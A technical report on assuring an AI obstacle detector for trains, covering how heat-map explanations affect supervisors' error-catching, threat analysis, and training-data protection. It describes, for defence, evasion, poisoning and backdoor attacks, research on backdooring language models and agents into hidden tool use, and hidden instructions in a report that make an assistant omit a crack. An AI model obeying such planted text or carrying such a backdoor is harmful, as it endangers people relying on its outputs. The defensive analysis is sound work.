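An explanation can match the network's calculation exactly and still be useless to the person who reads it. Suppose a remote supervisor sees the train detector's outputs, each with its camera image, and has to accept or reject them. A heat map makes the railway safer only if it helps the supervisor notice wrong outputs. Accepting outputs without being able to notice when they are wrong is called overreliance, and Kotowski and colleagues list it among nine security risks for AI in space operations. This makes sense, because an attacker who can cause a wrong output often also needs somebody to act on it.

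### Liking, trusting and catching errors

A study can measure whether users like an explanation, trust the system more, or catch more of its errors. Only the last bears on safety, and the other two are poor substitutes for it, although researchers often treat all three as the same.

Explanations can increase trust without improving accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support alone raised clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on diseased and on healthy cases) from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Conversely, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that radiologists rated several forms of AI advice about equally helpful,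 although one form led to clearly more accurate diagnoses.

Trust in a system should depend on how well it performs. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each diagnosed spacecraft anomalies with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy, once with explanations and once without. Explanations raised trust, but the agent's accuracy had no significant effect on it. With only 30 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of accuracy, but the result is still a reason not to use trust as evidence of safety.

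Counting how often people accept advice is no better a test. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* follows up an experiment in which air traffic controllers received their own earlier solutions, presented as the computer's advice, and rejected them in 25% of cases.

### Designing a trial

Tests of the train detector should use working supervisors, with the screens and time they would have on duty, because unrealistic conditions can distort the result. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, and could not return to an earlier image until the end of the examination. Their accuracy was lower than in other recent studies.

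One group of supervisors sees the detector's outputs with heat maps, and a comparison group sees the same outputs without them. Comparing the first group with people who have no detector at all would mix the effect of the explanation with that of the detector. The researchers also need to know which outputs are wrong, and to count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs separately. These invented results for 200 images show why:

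| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 18 of 180 | 4 of 180 |
| Correct decisions overall | 88% | 93% |

The heat maps improve overall accuracy by five percentage points, but the supervisors fail to catch four more of the detector's errors. If those errors are failures to detect people, the heat maps have made the railway more dangerous.

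A more detailed method is to ask for a decision before and after the person sees the advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, and uses two measures:

- **Relative positive AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
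- **Relative positive self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

If explanations lower the second figure, they are leading people to abandon correct judgements. However, supervisors who commit to an answer before seeing the advice may treat it differently from those who see it straight away. If the railway will show both at once, the main trial should too.

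The wrong outputs must include misses, because a detector that overlooks a person raises no alarm, and a supervisor who reviews only alarms never sees the image or its explanation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes how to stage such a failure in a driving simulator. Participants supervised a partially automated car that repeatedly overtook other vehicles and motorcyclists. The researchers made the car cross one motorcyclist's path as if it had not detected them, so that it would hit the motorcyclist unless the participant intervened. They varied the motorcyclist's position between trials to make the failure harder to anticipate. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) concerns displays intended to help drivers with this kind of failure, and the same set-up could test those displays with and without an explanation.

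Deciding how many errors to plant is harder. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors accept fewer than 1% of wrong outputs, the researchers would need to present about 300 wrong outputs and have supervisors reject every one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They would need more if some supervisors are much less careful than others. They can collect that many in a reasonable time only by making errors far more common than they will be in service. But a supervisor who sees an error every ten images will probably stay more alert than one who sees an error every few months, so the trial is likely to overstate how many errors supervisors catch in service.

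Researchers can also test whether people read the explanations critically. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses with the help of a model. For ten cases, the researchers randomly shuffled the features and their contributions in the explanations without telling the clinicians. Experts first checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to be medically plausible. For the train, testers could show supervisors a heat map from a different image. If it persuades them to accept the detector's output as often as the real one does, the display is making the detector more convincing without helping people check it.

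### The same heat maps in a factory and a hospital

The strongest positive result comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens electronics factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 product images for defects within 35 minutes. All saw the AI's quality score and a picture of a faultless product, and half also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All saw a score from the AI, and some also saw a heat map.

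| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The factory result is impressive. Real factory workers did a copy of their normal job, and the heat maps reduced both kinds of mistake. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without the heat maps, and almost three quarters of those who had them did better than the AI alone.

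Both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments were successes by balanced accuracy, as they report. The radiologists improved because they rejected fewer correct outputs, though they also accepted slightly more wrong ones. They found 90.4% of lesions both with and without the heat maps. If the train's supervisors responded like the radiologists, the railway would have fewer needless stops but no better protection against the detector's errors.

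### Explanations of wrong medical advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect people from a bad model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a biased one. About half also saw heat maps as explanations. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

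| | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, but even 7.2 points would make up for only about two thirds of the loss the biased model caused.

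The heat maps did show the problem. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the trial, gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician could have rejected the advice on this basis, but only by recognising what the map showed and realising that it should play no part in the diagnosis.

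The explanation often contains no such clue. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* points out that the features that contribute most to a model's correct predictions may also contribute most to its wrong ones. If the train detector mistakes a signal box for a person, the heat map may highlight the signal box as neatly as it would a person.

Written explanations have a similar weakness. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, with no time limit. One group had no AI. The others received one of three kinds of advice from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues say this was mainly because the radiologists could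 better judge whether the advice was correct.

Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. With the list, they followed a wrong first choice in 80.0% of such cases. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped by making radiologists more willing to follow correct advice. The advice was also better, with 80% of the step-by-step diagnoses correct compared with 75% of the plain ones. The step-by-step format still did better after statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every group, they found no significant effect.

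Smaller gains are common in medical imaging, and some people can get worse even when the average improves. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rates only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, AI advice raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Heat maps brought it to 88.5%, but the further improvement was not significant.

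### Air traffic controllers

Research with air traffic controllers has concentrated on acceptance, workload and understanding. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested software that proposes route changes to keep aircraft apart with 11 experienced controllers and 10 students. One version showed only the proposal, while the other added a heat map with safe route changes in green and unsafe ones in red. With the heat map, recordings of brain activity indicated a lower mental workload, and participants were more willing to use the tool. However, they did not expect it to improve their work more than the plain version would.

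Lower workload is ambiguous as a safety result because the heat map may have made the solution easier to check, or the controllers may have checked it less. A trial with planted errors would distinguish these two possibilities.

The interviews were less favourable than the questionnaires. The experts preferred the plain version and worried that heat maps would clutter the screen, hide critical information and narrow a controller's attention. Earlier experiments were also discouraging. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* tested 16 participants and found no significant difference in acceptance or workload between two displays that revealed the software's reasoning in different ways. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that controllers in the European MAHALO project responded to how closely the advice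 matched their own way of working, but the amount of explanation had no main effect.

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, come closer to studying errors. Controllers commented aloud while they watched two software agents direct simulated traffic. The display marked which other aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decision, so the controllers could compare this with their own professional judgement. One agent treated an aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers saw that the 12-knot difference was too small to matter. Their trust fell, appropriately, when an agent repeated a mistake. However, the findings are preliminary and include no error counts, and the agents followed rules or optimised plans instead of learning from data.

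Some of the work on agents that do learn has not yet reached air traffic controllers. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a network by trial and reward to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. At each step it could turn five degrees left, turn five degrees right or keep its heading. They measured how strongly the network's estimate of future reward responded to each input, and displayed the results as bars. The zone's coordinates had the longest bars when the aircraft was near the zone, and the distance to the target had the longest bar later.

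Mehmeti and colleagues describe a zone that always sits in the middle of the grid, so training would have given the network no information about what happens when the zone's coordinates change. A long bar for those coordinates is therefore weak evidence of how the network avoids the zone, even though it looks sensible. The experiment measured the network's sensitivity on a sample flight and involved no controllers, so it can't show whether they would understand the bars or use them to catch a bad decision.

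### Spacecraft and industrial plant

In the 2025 spacecraft experiment, participants performed better when the agent explained its recommendations. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) then compared two kinds of explanation. Basic explanations described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, while advanced ones gave numbers and detailed reasons. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations helped most in those cases.

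This suggests that people benefit from knowing how sure the system is. But participants saw the numbers and the reasons together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Diagnosing better on average also doesn't by itself show that participants caught more of the agent's mistakes.

Process-control researchers have long used realistic simulators. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that a rule-based aid improved nuclear operators' diagnoses in a 1991 experiment on a full reactor simulator at the Halden research project in Norway. The experiment tested the aid as a whole rather than explanations, but its method would suit a modern trial of explanations. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) raise the possibility of letting fail-safe automation run in the background in nuclear plants, leaving operators free for other work. If a component can fail dangerously,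 as the train detector can, hiding it would remove the chance of a person noticing the failure.

Explanations used in industry also have to make sense to people who don't know machine learning. In *Bridging the Gap*, a University of Strathclyde thesis, Amin (2026) converts SHAP values into plain text and markings on a pump's performance curve, a diagram pump engineers already use. Amin demonstrates the method on a model that predicts wear in a pump's thrust bearing, and validates it by measuring how well the SHAP results agree with engineering knowledge, including the physical laws that relate a pump's speed to its flow.

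A maintenance engineer will probably find the pump diagram much easier to read than a SHAP plot. But showing that an explanation agrees with physics doesn't show that it helps engineers catch errors. If the model makes a wrong prediction for a bad reason, a good explanation should conflict with engineering knowledge, and the engineer should notice. A trial could deliberately include such cases and compare how often engineers catch the errors with the pump diagram, with the SHAP plot, and with no explanation.

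### Why some explanations worked

The Siemens workers could check the heat map immediately by comparing the place it highlighted with a picture of a faultless product. Radiologists had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs, and they still had to decide whether a highlighted shadow was a lesion. This difference in the task is the most plausible reason for the different results, though the AI was also more accurate in the factory experiment. Without human help, its balanced accuracy was 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% in the hospital.

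Displayed confidence can't explain why the heat maps helped in the factory, because both groups saw the same score. Expertise doesn't explain much either, since both experiments used professionals, and Spitzer and colleagues found largely similar effects for radiologists with more and less experience. The form of the explanation clearly matters. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth.

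A railway could copy the factory's approach by marking the suspected obstacle and showing a stored picture of the same stretch of track when it was empty, so that the supervisor could compare the two. The stored picture might also help the supervisor spot a person the system had failed to detect and so had not marked. Weather, light and parked trains would make the comparison harder than in a factory, so the railway would have to test the approach itself.

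### When to show an explanation

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight controllers about 11 situations in which they might want an explanation. The controllers were less likely to want one when the AI's advice matched their own assessment. That is reasonable for someone with a busy screen, but if a supervisor and the detector both mistake a person for a shadow, the supervisor has no reason to ask for an explanation. A display that gives explanations only on request therefore needs another safeguard against shared mistakes, such as a second sensor.

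Controllers in the study by Cartocci and colleagues thought on-demand tools would be most useful in complex situations or under high workload. They considered heat maps better suited to training and planning than to live traffic. Train drivers' training could include examples of what the detector misses and simulator practice with planted failures. It should also include practice without the detector, because the controllers worried about losing their own skills and vigilance.

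The timing of advice also matters. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. But early advice is harder to judge independently, so the order that gives the best average accuracy may not be the one in which people accept the fewest wrong suggestions.

### What accident investigators need

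An accident investigator has days or months, so an explanation's clutter and reading time hardly matter. They can run the detector again on the stored image, repeat the explanation with other settings, and alter the image to see what changes.

People who don't want an explanation on a live display may still want one in the records. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight controllers, and all of them said they would need explanations to write a report. Seven said they would also need them to justify a decision to a supervisor.

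*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes software that keeps this kind of record. For each conflict between aircraft, the software stores how it classified the conflict, which strategy it chose from a ranked list and how the flight plans changed. Controllers and instructors can replay the decision step by step. The train detector's neural network has no such list of strategies to replay, but the railway should store any explanation the supervisor saw, along with the images and outputs. Recomputing the explanation later might produce a different heat map, and the investigator needs to know what the supervisor saw when they accepted the output.

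A trial for investigators would use recorded incidents whose causes the researchers had planted. One group would receive only the recordings, and another would also receive explanations. The researchers would count how many causes each group found and how often it settled on a wrong one. Settling on a wrong cause is more dangerous than finding none, because the railway might then fix something harmless and put the detector back into service with the fault still in it.

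## Working out how the component could be attacked

An accident investigator may find that somebody made the detector fail on purpose. Engineers try to anticipate this with a threat analysis, which has five steps:

1. List the assets, meaning everything an attacker could usefully reach, from the camera's view to the training footage.
2. For each asset, list who can reach it and what they know about the component.
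3. Name the attacks that this access makes possible.
4. Trace each attack to a hazard, a situation in which people could get hurt.
5. Rank the attacks and choose countermeasures.

The fourth step is easy to leave out because different teams usually handle safety and security. EASA's guidance in Soudain covers safety assessment and information security in separate sections. A security team might protect the detector's weights as a trade secret without asking what a stolen copy would let someone do to a train. The safety team already has a list of hazards, but may have considered only accidental causes.

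### Why hazard analysis misses attackers

Ordinary hazard analysis relies on unlikely events rarely coinciding. Suppose the train has a radar as well as a camera, and the train hits an object only if the sun is low (1% of the time), the object is of a kind the camera misses in low sun (5% of objects) and the radar is not working (0.1% of the time). If these conditions are independent, they coincide for one object in two million. An attacker who knows about the camera's weakness chooses that kind of object, waits for evening and disables the radar. The conditions then coincide every time, so the one-in-two-million figure does not apply to an attack.

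Random faults also tend to affect one train at a time. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a US non-profit research organisation's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who check an attack once on an offline copy of a model and can then use it whenever they like against many devices that run the same model. If 1,000 trains have the same weights, they all share the weakness.

The frequency of attacks is hard to estimate reliably enough to use in the calculation, because attackers adapt to defences and past attacks are therefore a poor guide to future ones. Hazard analysis still works for consequences, since it already describes what happens if the detector misses an object, whether or not somebody caused the miss.

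### Assets, access and knowledge

For the train detector, the first two steps might give this list.

| Asset | Who can reach it | What they probably know |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's view | Anyone beside the line | Only what is public |
| Training footage and labels | The developer's staff, labelling contractors, suppliers of footage | How the developer made the data |
| A pre-trained network the developer started from | Its publisher, and anyone who can alter the file | The starting weights |
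| The finished weights and software | The developer, maintenance staff, anyone who gets hold of a unit | Everything |
| Outputs, logs and explanations | Supervisors, maintenance staff, investigators | How the network reacts to particular images |

The standard terms for attackers' knowledge come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. In a "grey-box" attack, the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. For example, the attacker may know the network's design but not its weights.

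The analysis should assume that a determined attacker can eventually get a copy of the network, because the detector will be in service for decades, during which the railway will scrap some units and send others away for repair. Without a copy, an attacker beside the line is in the black-box position and can learn only whether a train brakes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a model. That is a small number for an online service, but beside a railway, each query needs a passing train, and staff will investigate unexplained stops. An attacker with a copy can make as many attempts as they like without anyone noticing.

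### What each attack needs and what it can cause

| Attack | Access needed | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The camera's view; a copy of the network or the ability to query it helps | A missed obstacle or a false one |
| Poisoning | Some of the training data or labels | Poor performance in general, or errors in chosen cases |
| Backdoor | The training data, training software or pre-trained model, and later the camera's view | A missed obstacle whenever the trigger is in view |
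| Model extraction | The ability to query the network, or a physical unit | No direct harm, but a copy for preparing other attacks |
| Exhausting computing time | The ability to choose inputs | A late answer, or none |
| Hidden instructions | A document that a language-model assistant will read | False or missing information, or unwanted actions by the assistant |

**Evasion** is often crude in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe an analysis of 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. The analysis found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. MITRE gives manual changes to inputs its highest maturity rating, "realized", and rates the optimised methods one level lower. An analyst who considers only sophisticated printed patterns could therefore overlook attacks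 that use a tarpaulin or a bright lamp.

Poisoning has mostly succeeded against systems that keep learning from the public. Vassilev and colleagues list cases including Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which the company withdrew within a day in 2016, and Gmail's spam filter, which attackers tried to corrupt with millions of emails. A train detector whose weights stay fixed in service is less exposed to poisoning. But if the developer retrains it on footage from the line, anyone who can stage scenes in front of the camera has some influence over the training data.

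**A backdoor** usually has to be planted during development and triggered later by showing the camera a particular trigger. Different people can carry out the two steps, and the second requires no technical knowledge. Ordinary test footage is unlikely to contain the trigger, so good test results are weak evidence that there is no backdoor. Defending against backdoors depends largely on controlling data and suppliers.

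Vassilev and colleagues report that model extraction cannot produce an exact copy of a model, and that building even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general. But a less accurate copy is often enough for an attacker, because an input that fools one network sometimes fools another. Attackers who have a physical unit may also be able to learn about its network from the unit's electromagnetic emissions, which researchers have used to recover simple networks.

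An attacker can **exhaust computing time** by choosing inputs that take unusually long to process. A network that does the same calculations for every image is hard to slow down this way, but software that examines each suspected object separately may slow down when there are hundreds of them. The detector has a tenth of a second to process each image. A timer that treats a late answer as a fault would make the train slow down instead of continuing without an answer from the detector.

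**Hidden instructions** affect the assistants around the detector more than the detector itself. Suppose maintenance engineers use a language model to summarise inspection reports, and a contractor's report contains text, invisible to the reader, that instructs the model to leave out a cracked wheel. The train could then stay in service with the crack. Kotowski and colleagues classify such attacks only as a way to extract information, which is too narrow for this case, but MITRE's definition covers any unintended behaviour. If the assistant can also close work orders, the attacker may be able to make it close them. An engineer should therefore read the original report before approving a safety-related repair.

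### Where the catalogues fall short for physical systems

The NIST taxonomy and *ATLAS* are good checklists for the third step, and *ATLAS* is easier to keep current. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that *ATLAS* is now released monthly and its techniques can be filtered by maturity. A collaboration with industry has added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and expanded its coverage of language models and AI agents.

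*ATLAS* includes physical attacks. It has an entry for attackers who influence a model through the place where its data are collected, and MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* covers printed patterns, disguises, decoys and lights aimed at sensors. *ATLAS* is much weaker on the consequences of attacks. It divides harm outside the attacked system into financial, reputational, societal and user harm and intellectual property theft, and none of the descriptions mentions bodily injury. It lists attacks on computing time under "cost harvesting" and describes the eventual harm as financial, although on a train such an attack could delay the brakes.

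The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues groups attacks by whether they compromise a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Making the detector miss a person and making it see a person who isn't there are both integrity violations, although the first could kill someone and the second stops the train. The taxonomy excludes accidental flaws and conventional cyberattacks, and it doesn't recommend how much risk to accept because that depends on the application. MITRE covers attacks on industrial control systems in a separate catalogue, ATT&CK. Someone analysing the train therefore has to combine several lists, then add the speeds, distances and braking curves that determine whether a wrong label leads to an accident.

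### Whether laboratory attacks work on real products

Most published attacks target research networks, so an analyst needs to know whether they also work on finished products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system and reports that its altered signs consistently fooled a car in real driving. The result proved such attacks are possible, but not that they work on cars in general.

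Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this more broadly in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent cars, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US, and rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a network. They designed each attack on two publicly available networks, which gave six patterns for the stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign. They then drove each car towards each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on an empty car park roof. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

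| Car and sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Does the car remember a sign that disappears? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, though both worked in all three runs. In the original papers, the average success rate was 51.6% when the attacks were transferred to other networks. The published rates also didn't predict which attacks would work on the cars. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, never worked, while one version of the attack with the lowest, 18.9%, fooled Car 2 every time.

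Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains much of the difference. They showed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it, whereas a false sign has to work only once. Suppose a pattern has an even chance of working in each of five stages of the approach, independently:

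chance of hiding a real sign = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Measurements with printed patterns and research networks showed a similar but smaller contrast. For one published method, Wang and colleagues calculated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating a false one against networks the patterns were not designed for. They did not try false signs on the cars.

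Memory can't be the whole explanation, so differences between the cars' networks must matter too. Car 1 has no such memory for stop signs but resisted all six patterns, while Car 2 has one and was fooled by two.

The low overall rate is reassuring about ready-made attacks but less so about a determined attacker. Wang and colleagues used patterns designed without access to the cars' software and did not refine them on the cars. Someone who owns the car could keep adjusting a pattern until it works. Three runs are also few, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three about one time in twenty.

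### One attack traced from access to countermeasure

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues include an attack on a signalling classifier among their examples, so the railway industry knows about the problem. The table follows one such attack on the train detector through all five steps.

| Step | Result for the train detector |
|---|---|
| Asset | The camera's view |
| Access and knowledge | A person beside the line, with no copy of the detector's network |
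| Attack | Evasion, using a printed pattern on an object left on the track |
| Effect on the system | The network reports too few obstacles for the software to confirm one |
| Hazard | The train brakes too late and hits the object |
| Rank | High, because people could die and the access is easy |
| Countermeasure | A radar that can trigger the brakes by itself |

Whether the attack leads to a collision depends on the train as well as the network. Suppose the train travels at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), brakes at 1 m/s² and would normally detect the object at 600 metres. Its stopping distance is

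27.8² / (2 × 1) ≈ 386 metres

The pattern therefore has to work while the train covers the 214 metres from 600 to 386 metres away, which takes 7.7 seconds, or 77 images. After that, an alarm can no longer prevent the collision but can make it less severe. Braking from 200 metres away would reduce the speed at impact to about 69 km/h.

The pattern only has to work in some of the 77 images. If the software confirms an obstacle when it detects one in nine of the last twelve images, the attacker needs to prevent detection in four of every twelve. If three detections are enough, the attacker needs to prevent it in ten. The lower threshold makes hiding an object harder but makes false obstacles easier to create, whether by accident or on purpose, so the developer can't choose the threshold from accidental error rates alone.

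The car tests provide little evidence about whether a pattern would work against the train's detector. They started about 50 metres from the sign, while the detector has to recognise an object several hundred metres away, where it fills far fewer pixels. The developer will have to test patterns on the actual detector at those distances.

Adding a radar helps because a printed pattern doesn't affect it, but only if the software brakes when *either* sensor reports an obstacle. If both have to agree, fooling the camera is still enough. Braking on either report will also cause more needless stops. The analyst then has to repeat the same steps for the radar, since an attacker may choose an object that reflects radio waves poorly.

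Creating a false obstacle needs the same access and, judging by the research on signs, may be easier. The immediate hazard is smaller, perhaps passengers falling during emergency braking. But MITRE also lists attacks that flood a system with false detections to waste reviewers' time. Supervisors who get used to dismissing false alarms at one location may dismiss a real one.

### What explanations give away

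Explanations are meant to reveal how a model works, and an attacker can use this information too. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish black-box attacks that use only the model's final label from those that also use its confidence scores. An attacker who has the scores can use them to estimate the model's gradients. An interface that returns a gradient-based explanation saves the attacker much of this work.

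The effect is easiest to see with a linear version of the bearing model:

output = w₁ × vibration + w₂ × temperature + w₃ × load + b

If a linear model has three unknown weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and an unknown bias, an attacker who sees only its output needs four suitable queries to work out all four numbers. The gradient consists of the three weights, so a single query that returns both the output and the gradient reveals the whole model. For a neural network, a gradient describes the model's behaviour only near one input, but it contains a number for every pixel. Counterfactuals can be even more useful to an attacker, because a counterfactual image may already be a working evasion attack. Grad-CAM reveals less, since its heat map may contain only 49 values.

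The risk depends on who can choose the inputs. A driver who sees heat maps of the train's own camera images can't use them for a systematic search. The satellite service that Kotowski and colleagues built is designed to explain any sample a user submits, at a chosen level of detail. That is reasonable inside an agency's own network, but a railway supplier should not offer such a service to the public. MITRE also warns that logs and metadata can reveal details of a model, so the recordings that regulators require for accident investigations need protection too.

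None of this justifies withholding explanations from supervisors or assessors. Hiding the heat maps achieves little if an attacker can take the weights from a scrapped unit. It makes more sense to limit who can submit their own inputs and how often, and to log the requests.

### Ranking attacks when AI can do the expert work

Since there is no usable probability of attack, the analyst has to rank attacks by other criteria. Particularly useful ones are how severe the hazard is, how hard the access is to get, whether one successful attack works on the whole fleet, and how soon anyone would notice. *FRAME* (2025) offers a risk assessment method for people who know their own system but are not experts in attacks on machine learning. The method is supported by a structured dataset of known attacks, which helps to make the analyst's list of attacks complete. But ranking attacks by their published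 success rates can mislead, and would have put the wrong attack first for Car 2.

Security analysts often also consider how much expertise an attack requires, but the need for expertise is becoming a weak reason to rank an attack low. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release notes for ATT&CK, include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The case does not show how much effort AI saved, and the target was not a physical machine-learning component.

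The work behind the car tests suggests more clearly which steps AI agents could shorten. None of the three attacks had published code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original researchers. Capable coding agents can do much of this kind of work, but they can't put up signs or drive past them, which took the team more than two hours per car. For the train, an attack that needs only software and a stolen copy of the network should therefore move up the list, while one that needs repeated trials beside a working line remains harder.

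By these criteria, a backdoor in the pre-trained network and a pattern that hides an object rank near the top for the train. The backdoor is harder to plant, but it could affect every train and remain unnoticed until someone uses it. Theft of the weights also ranks near the top, even though it injures nobody, because it makes evasion much easier to prepare. False obstacles rank lower as long as supervisors still investigate every alarm. The analyst should revisit the ranking whenever the developer changes a supplier, retrains the network or adds a new way to query it.

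## Protecting training data, models and suppliers' parts

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, so the developer of the train detector has to keep tampered data and files out during development, then check for any that got in.

### How little poisoned data is enough

A few hundred malicious documents can be enough to poison a language model, even among millions of others. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's training data, meant to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

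The figure of 250 doesn't hold for every backdoor, and gibberish is probably easy to teach. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent use its software tools in ways the user doesn't see. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however small the rest of the training set was. In both studies, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training set. For image networks, the review *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* puts the number at 200 to 400, whether the training set has 10,000 images or a million. If the train developer has two million images, 400 would be 0.02% of them.

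An attacker can also do damage without a trigger, by changing labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing 48 labels, 0.5% of the dataset, caused a network that recognises vehicles by sound to classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks were rare, with only about 182 in the training data, which made the attack easier and left no detectable change in overall accuracy. If 1% of the train detector's test images contain a person, missing every one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. The developer should therefore report accuracy separately for each kind of obstacle.

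### Recording and controlling the data

For each batch of footage, the developer should record which camera filmed it, where and when, who labelled it, and what software processed it. Few people should be able to change the data, and nobody should be able to approve their own changes. A second person can relabel a random sample to check the contractors' labels.

Once the dataset is final, software computes each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The developer signs the list of hashes and checks the files against it before every training run. *Sentry* (2025) argues that datasets and models both need such checks at every step of the supply chain, since an attack can happen at any step.

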